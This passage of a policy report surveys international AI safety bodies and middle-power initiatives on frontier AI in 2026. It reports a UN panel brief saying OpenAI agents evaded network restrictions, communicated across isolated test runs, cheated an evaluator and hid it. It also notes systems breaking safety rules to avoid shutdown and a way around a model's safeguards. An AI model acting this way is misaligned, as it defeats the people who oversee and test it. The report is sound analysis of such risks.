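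### How much depends on the United States?

American companies build most frontier models, so the Network could coordinate in name only unless the US government commits to it. There is evidence for this criticism. The United States hosted the first meeting, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list it among the participants in the third exercise. The US government later rejected a French proposal for a G7 group to test advanced AI.

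Membership has not given the others access to the most important models either. Britain tested Mythos under its own agreement with Anthropic, while the EU was still seeking access to frontier models two months later.

The criticism is too harsh when applied to testing methods. The other nine members finished a demanding exercise without American testers, using software from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the harder hacking tasks. The Seoul guide also builds on a publication by the American standards agency. American engineers and their foreign colleagues can share ways of testing even when their governments are not close. A joint warning about a new American model would be much harder to produce, because it would require permission from the developer and perhaps from the US government.

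### How Bengio's report is written

Governments learn little from joint tests about dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. For those, they rely on scientists to assess all the available evidence. The International AI Safety Report is the longest-running attempt at such an assessment. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with an update in between.

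A team of more than 30 people writes the International AI Safety Report under Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A complete draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers consider all the comments but have the final say over the text, so a government's nominee can object to a passage but can't block it.

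The panel for Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report 2026 had nominees from the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China but not the United States. Many American academics still helped with the report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also reviewed it before publication. These companies can correct technical mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they also have an interest in how serious the risks of their products appear.

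Under the rules of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues must explain where and why experts disagree. They must try to reach a consensus, but can record dissenting views if they fail. The 2026 edition therefore presents opposing views on human extinction, but it does conclude that existing systems had only rudimentary abilities to undermine human control.

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, including on how to resolve this dilemma.

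The second edition of the International AI Safety Report drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. This leaves more room for loss of control but removes several of the harms that officials in Africa and Latin America consider most urgent. For those, the report refers readers to other assessments, including the UN's.

### The UN panel and its September brief

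The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and later appointed its 40 members. At the panel's first meeting in March 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that only two other world leaders had mentioned AI when he raised it at the Assembly in 2017, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

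The members come from 37 countries, serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The two chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Eight members are from Africa, whereas only three African countries have nominees on the panel for Bengio's report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July and plans a fuller one in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The preliminary report covers work, health, human rights, children and control of AI. The panel wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that in laboratory tests some systems had broken safety rules to avoid being switched off. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess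 frontier models.

Ressa told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific agreement to be included, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). No member has to endorse every point, so readers can't assume that all 40 members accept a given sentence.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first short brief, about the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel drew on disclosures from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents had got round network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps, according to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

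The panel concluded that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious conclusion was that current training can give agents goals that conflict with what people want, and that such agents may knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. Better network security would have helped with the first problem, but it might not contain a more capable agent that understood the safeguards and planned around them.

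In February, Bengio's report had found the conditions for loss of control mostly in laboratories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that in September Bengio said a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it recommended no policy. At the launch, several members warned against apocalyptic language, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

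### Doubts about the panel's independence

The panel's findings do not need the UN's approval, which protects them from government influence, but protecting them from the AI industry's influence is harder. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. One of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, was among those who warned against alarming language. That may be sound scientific advice, but her employer gives sceptics a reason to question it.

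Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel had not shown how it ensures its independence. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the companies it assesses. The panel's September brief was critical of OpenAI, so there is no obvious sign that these links softened it. But these concerns will give governments an easy reason to dismiss future findings they dislike.

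### Research priorities that rivals can share

The Singapore Consensus has a narrower purpose. It lists what researchers should work on next, not what they already know. For the 2026 edition, the organisers drew up proposals from Bengio's report and other research agendas, sent them to a 14-member steering committee and all participants, and revised the text after several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore in May to discuss it. Staff from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance contributed alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all in a personal capacity.

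*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* groups safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and helping society withstand failures. The contributors made the fourth a separate area in 2026 because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Competitors can agree on these priorities because some safety research gives nobody much of an advantage. The contributors compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety.

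Their priorities on loss of control include:

- tests that still work when a model knows that someone is testing it
- clear red lines for abilities that would let a model undermine human control
- ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems
- ways for public authorities to learn about powerful models that companies use only internally

The last two items on the list address the danger that the directors of Britain's institute described to their prime minister in November. The list does not extend to policy, which made agreement easier. Scientists in Beijing and California can both want a test that detects deception without agreeing on who should stop a model that fails it. Because the document records points of broad agreement, it includes little about what the participants disputed.

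### Faster than the climate panel, but with less commitment

The usual model for such work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports governments use in climate negotiations.

| Body | Pace | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Six to seven years for each round of reports | Help to choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries |
| International AI Safety Report | About a year between editions, with updates | Nominate advisers, who can't block the text |
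| UN panel on AI | Yearly reports, with briefs in between | Appoint the members through the General Assembly; do not approve the text |
| Singapore Consensus | Editions in 2025 and 2026 | Singapore organises it; officials from several countries contribute personally |

A round of IPCC reports takes longer than the time since ChatGPT's release. The UN panel on AI, by contrast, published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in two months after OpenAI disclosed it. Because briefs are produced so quickly, they receive less scientific scrutiny than the panel's full reports.

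Requiring governments to approve a summary is slow and gives diplomats a chance to weaken the wording. But a government that has approved a summary can't easily claim later that it never accepted the science. None of the AI reports commits governments in this way. During the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding its administration and more say in choosing experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, had represented the developing countries at the UN. Both sides had a point, since the panel would lose credibility if governments interfered, and governments might ignore it if they had no part in it.

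The three AI bodies also depend on many of the same people. Bengio chairs one, co-chairs another and sits on the steering committee of the third. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers of the report Bengio chairs, contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and two of the report's senior advisers are members of the UN panel. This overlap is what Haas would expect of an epistemic community, and it helps explain why the three bodies describe loss of control in such similar terms. It also means that ministers who read all three are not getting independent opinions.

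### Has any of this changed a decision?

The clearest effects are on later research. During the Network's third exercise, testers noticed that agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. In response, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a joint test of that problem. The African safety agenda took its risk categories from Bengio's report, which was also meant to guide Canada's research programme, although that programme's directors left out the danger of human extinction.

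It is much harder to find a law, a budget or a ban on some use of AI that a government adopted because of one of these reports. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to Bengio's 2026 edition to call on governments to close gaps in risk management alongside innovation. He called for regulation only in October, after Mythos and the summer's break-ins. The report may have helped him recognise those events as a warning, but it had not been enough by itself to make him call for regulation.

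The UN panel released its September brief on the same day that 20 national leaders and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. The leaders must have agreed on their text before the brief was public, so the brief is unlikely to have persuaded them. Some may have read the panel's July report, however.

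## What have leaders outside the United States and China asked for together, and can they get it?

Middle powers put forward three joint proposals on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. Finland and Norway led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, and France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. Britain then proposed a "Manchester Compact" for November 2027, when it will host the G20. The two calls are voluntary, and neither the American nor the Chinese government was among their first signatories. The Manchester Compact does not yet have a text.

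### The red lines campaign

Scientists and campaigners had asked governments for something stricter a year earlier. CeSIA, the French AI safety non-profit, and two partner organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples included giving an AI system command of nuclear weapons and allowing a system to copy itself without human permission. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached an agreement.

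The leaders who signed the 2026 texts asked mainly for procedures, such as tests, reports and meetings, rather than red lines, which forbid an act no matter how carefully someone performs it. Procedures are easier to agree on because a government can support testing without deciding which result would be unacceptable.

### The Call for Control

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the newspaper VG that the concerns of people at AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published it on 21 September with the leaders of 18 other countries and the European Commission. Their text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

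1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
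3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The leaders directed their first demand, for mandatory tests, at companies. But only a law can make a test mandatory for an unwilling company, and the signatories did not promise to pass one. The second demand addresses a common complaint in Africa and India that poorer countries have to rely on other people's tests.

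The third request is the most ambitious and the least developed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the leaders neither set thresholds nor created an agency. The new institution would therefore have to set the thresholds, which governments have put off doing since the Seoul summit.

Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material at sites that states have declared. AI inspectors would also need something to count, and computing power is the best candidate because large data centres are hard to hide. Most of these data centres are in the United States, which would have to let the inspectors in. A finished model is harder to track than uranium because anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

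The first signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Canada and Australia. No Latin American country signed at the launch, and neither did India, Japan, South Korea, Britain or France. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that safeguards require international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times.

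President Trump responded the same week, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had been talking to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When reporters asked his AI minister whether Canada was leading the international effort, the minister pointed to domestic legislation and to C$150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

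By 22 October, 30 countries and the Commission supported the Call, ten more countries than a month earlier. Støre and Stubb held the first follow-up meeting online on 28 October. The Turkish foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, proposed opening the Network of AI testing institutes to every willing country, writing voluntary guidelines for critical fields, and having countries recognise one another's safety evaluations, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries took part, and Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested states will now study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. This is modest progress, though many international declarations never lead to a follow-up meeting.

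### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron's meeting on 9 November got governments and developers to sign the same text, which the Call for Control had not done. About 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations, among them Bengio's LawZero. Seven companies attended the meeting, so at least three of the ten signed without being there.

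The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. They also committed to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format and collecting them in a public repository. Outsiders could then compare different companies' models directly, which is difficult while each company chooses its own tests and how to report the results.

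Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and provide ways to interrupt them. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. The signatories also promised better early warnings about serious incidents, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color.

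Signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. The commitment therefore adds little in the EU, which already has the AI Act and its Code of Practice. It requires nothing of developers in countries whose authorities have set no standards for frontier models.

The table shows where the main governments and companies stood when each text came out. A dash in the last column means no reason was reported.

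| Government or company | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed | No state, company or organisation can manage the risks alone |
| France | Did not sign | Hosted and signed | Macron: AI poses "real risks" to collective security |
| Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, United Arab Emirates and nine others | Signed | Not among the first signatories | For signing in September: the risks cross borders (Singapore) |
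| Britain | Did not sign | Attended without signing | None given directly; Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to pursue standards through the G20 |
| Japan | Did not sign | Attended without signing | Countries can oversee frontier AI in different ways |
| Sierra Leone | Did not sign | Attended without signing | – |
| United States | Did not sign | Treasury secretary attended without signing | Trump rejects global control of AI |
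| China | Did not sign | Did not sign | – |
| Google, Meta | Not open to companies | Did not sign | – |

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counted Japan among the endorsers, but the official list does not include it. Japan's Sakana AI did sign, as did Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy and Synthesia of Britain, all from countries whose governments were not among the first signatories. These are smaller developers. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta did not sign. Their absence matters more because both have the computing power to train frontier models.

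Critics mostly objected to the lack of enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA complained the Call had no enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he disagreed with nothing in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The OpenAI and Anthropic signatures still have some value, because a journalist or member of parliament can now quote a specific promise when either company refuses an outside test. The Seoul commitments gave British politicians a similar basis for criticizing Google DeepMind in 2025.

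By late November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, Macron said in a video message to an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The number of countries may be below 18, since some have two leaders who could sign, as Finland did in September.

UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states at the Bridgetown summit for a multilateral framework on managing AI risks within a year. The organisers wanted shared principles that each country could adapt, not a treaty. A UN official told the meeting that rich countries have about 500 teams able to respond to incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A shared system for reporting incidents would do little for a country without such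 a team.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham had promised in September, in his own speech to the UN General Assembly, to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026)). He named the intended agreement after his AI Security Institute warned him about AI systems that build their successors. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, he wants the agreement to ensure that people can notice when a system goes wrong and intervene, and that developers are open about the risks they find. He also wants independent experts to be able to test the most advanced models, and the most dangerous capabilities to be kept from people likely to misuse them. Carney welcomed the plan the next day.

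These aims are close to those of the two earlier texts, but a G20 compact could cover nearly every frontier developer, because the United States and China are both members, as are India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Finland and Norway could publish their Call without US approval, but the G20 normally adopts its declarations by consensus, so Burnham will have to persuade Trump or accept wording that Trump doesn't mind.

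Timing is another difficulty, because the speed-up that the institute's directors described could come before the G20 leaders next meet, in November 2027. Britain can publish the institute's draft standards before that meeting, and companies could begin to follow them voluntarily.

### Conditions on market access

Since the United States has refused to join, the other governments need a way to influence American companies without its help. Macron proposed one at Bridgetown, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain market access. A developer that refused independent testing would lose its customers in every country that applied the rule.

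A rule of this kind could probably get developers to accept testing. An evaluation costs little compared with training a model, and far less than a developer would lose by giving up the customers at stake. The EU already has this power over its own market, and most leading developers have stayed and signed its Code of Practice. More expensive demands would be harder to enforce. If governments asked a company to delay its best model by a year, the company might give up some of those governments' markets and sell elsewhere.

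A threat also works only if the company believes the government will carry it out. Banks and ministries outside the United States increasingly want frontier models to find holes in their own networks, and a government that bans such a model exposes those networks to attackers who still have it. Competition reduces this problem, because if one developer refuses testing, customers can switch to a rival that accepts it. But customers would have few alternatives if Washington ordered all American developers to refuse.

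Even a well-enforced rule about sales would not apply to the models that companies use only internally, which worried the British directors most.

### Chip equipment and Pax Silica

Controlling hardware could also affect those internal models, because companies need chips to train and run them. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, signed both calls. In theory, the Dutch government could refuse to license exports of ASML's new machines until the buyers of the resulting chips accepted inspection.

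The plan has serious weaknesses. The United States could retaliate by cutting off ASML's supply of light sources from California, which would stop its production. ASML's machines already in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would keep making chips for as long as someone maintained them. An embargo would hurt TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix before it slowed any AI developer, and none of the three is based in a country that had signed either call when it was launched.

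The United States has been organising the same countries for a different purpose. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a pact to secure the AI hardware supply chain, from minerals to finished chips, and reduce dependence on China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Australia joined at the start, and the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign at the time.

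Pax Silica members can still support AI safety, and Australia, Singapore and the Emirates also signed the Call for Control. But a country can't easily promise Washington a reliable supply of chip technology and also threaten to withhold it over safety testing. Members get investment and better access to American technology in return for reliable supply. The Call for Control offers them nothing comparable, and its text does not mention chips. The San Francisco Declaration reinforces the promise to Washington for Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

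### Pooling the testers

Governments could cooperate on testing with much less political difficulty. Several have already set up partnerships between their institutes. Canada has agreements with Britain, South Korea and Australia, and the Australian one covers joint research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. France and Germany have a similar arrangement.

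Fidan's proposal for mutual recognition would give the cooperating governments more leverage over developers. At present a developer may face a different evaluation in each country and can ignore most of them. If 30 governments accepted one another's results, a company would save money by taking a single thorough test, which Anthropic's Japanese branch has said it wants. Failing that test could also shut the company out of 30 markets at once.

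But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient tester. A government that wanted to attract AI companies could offer an easy evaluation, and the other 29 would have to accept the results. Members would need to check one another's work, and the Network's exercises show how much two teams' results can differ even when both are trying to be strict. Mutual recognition also has no effect where no law makes the sale of a model depend on its test results.

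### Building an alternative

Some researchers think middle powers will have little influence until they own a frontier model. In a blueprint that the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented in November 2025, Bengio, CeSIA and researchers at Oxford, Munich and other European universities proposed that countries pool computing power, data and skilled people to develop AI together. Four months later, Canada and Norway agreed to explore working together on frontier models with safety as a "foundational design principle" (Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026)).

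A shared model would strengthen the threat to close markets, because customers would have an alternative. It would also protect its owners from another order like the one on Mythos. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made a similar argument in December, saying that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies.

So far, most of the money has gone to national champions. Canada is investing C$1.6 billion in Cohere. On 3 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that ASML and Mistral would develop European computing capacity together, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Eighty companies presented about 30 other projects worth just over €3 billion in total. These sums will not soon close the gap in computing power with the American companies. The ASML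 announcement suggests that the Dutch government sees the company more as a way to build Europe's AI industry than as a way to bargain over safety.

A new frontier developer might also make the world less safe. It would join the race that the heads of the existing companies say they can't slow down alone, and it would be under pressure to release models quickly to justify the public money. Its founders could answer that a project owned by several governments can wait. Mistral's last place in the July 2026 ranking of risk management shows that European ownership doesn't guarantee caution, but Mistral is a private company with investors, so a government-owned project might behave differently.

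### Starting from national interest

American security guarantees limit how far most of these governments will go. Eleven of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control belong to NATO, including Finland, which has a long border with Russia. Australia is also a US treaty ally, and Bahrain hosts an American fleet. Their leaders can sign a text that Trump dislikes, but a trade dispute over access to American AI models might put more important things at risk. Gideon Rachman, the chief foreign affairs commentator at the Financial Times, is among those who doubt how much the middle powers can achieve together.

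Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and the middle powers, argues that these countries should start from their national interests. A commitment that serves only a global good is easy to drop when it becomes expensive, whereas a finance ministry will keep paying for tests that protect its own banks. In April, Canadian and British officials responded to Mythos within days because their banks were exposed, which fits this view.

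National interests can also divide countries. The Emirates want American chips, the Netherlands wants customers for ASML, and Kenya wants help with phone fraud. None of these aims requires an institution that can verify what happens inside a Californian data centre. Countries that start from national interest would therefore probably agree on shared testing and incident reports before anything like the third demand of the Call for Control. Preventing loss of control is in every country's interest too, because a system that escaped its developer could damage any of them, but each government may hope that others will prevent it.

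### Enforcing the laws that exist

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the leaders are focusing on the wrong problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that politicians are losing control of the companies, not the technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and existing laws against hacking. He expected the irresponsible behaviour to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions, according to cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

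The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so only a company with annual sales above about €33 billion could be fined €1 billion. Prison is much less likely because hacking laws generally require prosecutors to prove that someone meant to gain unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Civil liability would be easier to apply because victims could claim compensation without proving intent. However, the Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so keeping the Paris Call's promise to clarify who pays for large-scale damage would fill a gap.

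Spielkamp's approach doesn't need American consent, but it has a narrower reach, since most signatories of the Call for Control outside the EU have no comparable law to enforce. It may also be slower than he hopes. If the Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies can invoke the Act's exemption for research and testing. If they win, the Commission would have to ask legislators to change the Act, which took more than three years to negotiate and adopt.

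## What does building awareness across borders require?

The Call for Control and the Paris Call assume that officials in different countries will recognise the same danger and tell one another about it. To do that, officials need terms that keep their meaning in translation, a way to describe extreme risks so that people will listen, a way to check what a model can do, and someone to call when it goes wrong.

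### Translating "safety" and "security"

English uses "safety" for preventing harm that a system causes by itself and "security" for protecting against people who intend harm. Other languages divide these meanings differently.

| Language | Accidents and a system's own behaviour | Attacks on computers | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | safety | security | security |
| French | *sécurité* or *sûreté*, depending on the field | *sécurité* | *sécurité nationale* |
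| German | *Sicherheit* | *Sicherheit* | *nationale Sicherheit* |
| Japanese | *anzen*, or the loanword *sēfuti* | the loanword *sekyuriti* | *anzen hoshō* |
| Korean | *anjeon* | *boan* | *anbo* |

The French names of the state institute INESIA and the campaigning non-profit CeSIA both contain *sécurité*. In English, INESIA works on "security" and CeSIA on "safety", a contrast French readers would not see. French also has the word *sûreté*, but its meaning depends on the industry. In nuclear power it means preventing accidents, while in aviation it means preventing hijackings and other attacks. An engineer who came to AI from one of these fields could easily misunderstand a colleague from the other.

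Germans use *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, and add another word when they need to be precise, as in *Betriebssicherheit* (operational safety). Germany's new institute separates the two, assigning safety to one agency and security to another.

Korean has two common words for "security": *boan*, which suggests protecting computers, and *anbo*, which suggests national defense and intelligence. A translator therefore has to decide which one Britain meant when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute works on both, and also on loss of control, which Koreans would normally put under *anjeon* (safety).

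Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published an official text in two languages when it signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) gives the institute's Japanese name using a phonetic spelling of the English words "safety institute". This avoids *anzen*, the Japanese word for safety, which is also the first half of the term for national security, but ordinary readers may find the borrowed word harder to understand.

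The two versions of the memorandum's summary otherwise match closely. Both describe an exchange of information on how companies can evaluate their models, but the Japanese version refers to the models' "potential risks" and the English only to "risks", so the Japanese makes the danger sound slightly more hypothetical. This doesn't matter in the memorandum, but in a treaty, a government that wanted to delay could use a similar difference to argue that its duties had not yet begun.

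Word choice can also affect who makes decisions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes "securitisation", in which officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may settle it outside ordinary politics. RUSI counts the new names of the British and American institutes among the signs of this. In a language with a single word for safety and security, members of parliament could vote for an institute to prevent accidents and later find that the security services control it.

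Negotiators can avoid some of this confusion by describing events instead of naming categories. The Seoul ministers did this in 2024 when they wrote about models that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. The word "control" also needs care. *Contrôle* in French and *Kontrolle* in German often mean an inspection, so a reader could take a call for "control of AI" as a request for more inspections.

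### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Even a perfectly translated warning can fail if the audience thinks it distracts from other problems. Critics in poorer countries fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from fraud, bias and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers.

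Three online experiments included 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines and their opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

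The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. A dash marks a measure with no reported result.

| Experiment | Participants | AI could cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Impact of present harms (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | +0.28 | +0.18 | – | – |
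| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | – | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | +0.25 | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 predictions, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After correcting for this, they found that only the two increases in the catastrophe column and the +0.18 for present harms were statistically significant. The catastrophe headlines therefore made people more worried about catastrophe without reliably making them less worried about anything else. In the June experiment, participants in every group still thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

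Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June. But half the participants in May were British and everyone in June was American, so the June experiment can't show whether the headlines affected Britons differently.

None of the three experiments included anyone outside the United States and Britain. The participants came from an online panel and had presumably heard of AI. In India, where many people know little about AI, a headline about extinction might be the first thing someone learned about the subject. Its effect there could be larger, smaller or reversed.

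The experiments also do not address the critics' complaint about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this point. It discusses the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, and notes that funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions. A reader can worry about a second danger without worrying less about the first, but a ministry with ten specialists has to choose what they work on.

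People can also believe a warning and still do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in their own lives to connect with the end of humanity. They found that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

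That advice has a drawback for anyone worried about loss of control. People who join a campaign because they fear for their jobs will probably ask their government to protect jobs, and testing a model for deception would do little to help them.

Singapore's officials have warned about both misuse and loss of control. Three days after the prime minister signed the Call for Control, the country's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, told a conference that bad people using capable models were "probably worse today" than models escaping control. The two positions are compatible, since Singapore's advice to limit what an AI agent can access helps with both dangers. But a foreign diplomat who heard only one of these messages would misjudge what Singapore wants.

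### Testing a model or trusting someone else

A government that accepts that AI can be dangerous still has to judge how dangerous a particular model is. If it can't test the model itself, it has to rely on the developer, the American government or another country's testers. In June 2026, a developer and the American government disagreed about how dangerous a model was.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable, released three days earlier, was a version of Mythos with safeguards that made it suitable for general sale. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called this extension unprecedented. The only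 quick way for Anthropic to comply was to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same.

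Some observers thought the administration had issued the order to punish Anthropic, which it had quarrelled with for months. Others replied that the company had invited the order by describing its own product as dangerous (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Britain could judge the dispute partly on its own evidence, because its AI Security Institute had helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. Most governments had no test results of their own, so they had to rely on either the company, which was losing sales, or the administration, which had not published its evidence.

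When the United States relaxed the controls at the end of June, the commerce secretary said his department had worked to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Other governments could learn little from that statement about whether the model was safe for them.

Japan had obtained access to the earlier Mythos model through diplomacy. On 12 May, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Japan's three largest banks in Tokyo. The banks wanted to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own defences, and the Japanese government had asked the American government to let them, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*.

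Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced on 22 May that Bessent had told her access to Claude Mythos would come within two weeks (Jiji Press' *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026)). On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese banks (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026)). The cybersecurity minister was pleased that "the door opened", according to Kyodo's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. The Commerce Department's letter arrived ten days later, but it covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said access to its other models would continue.

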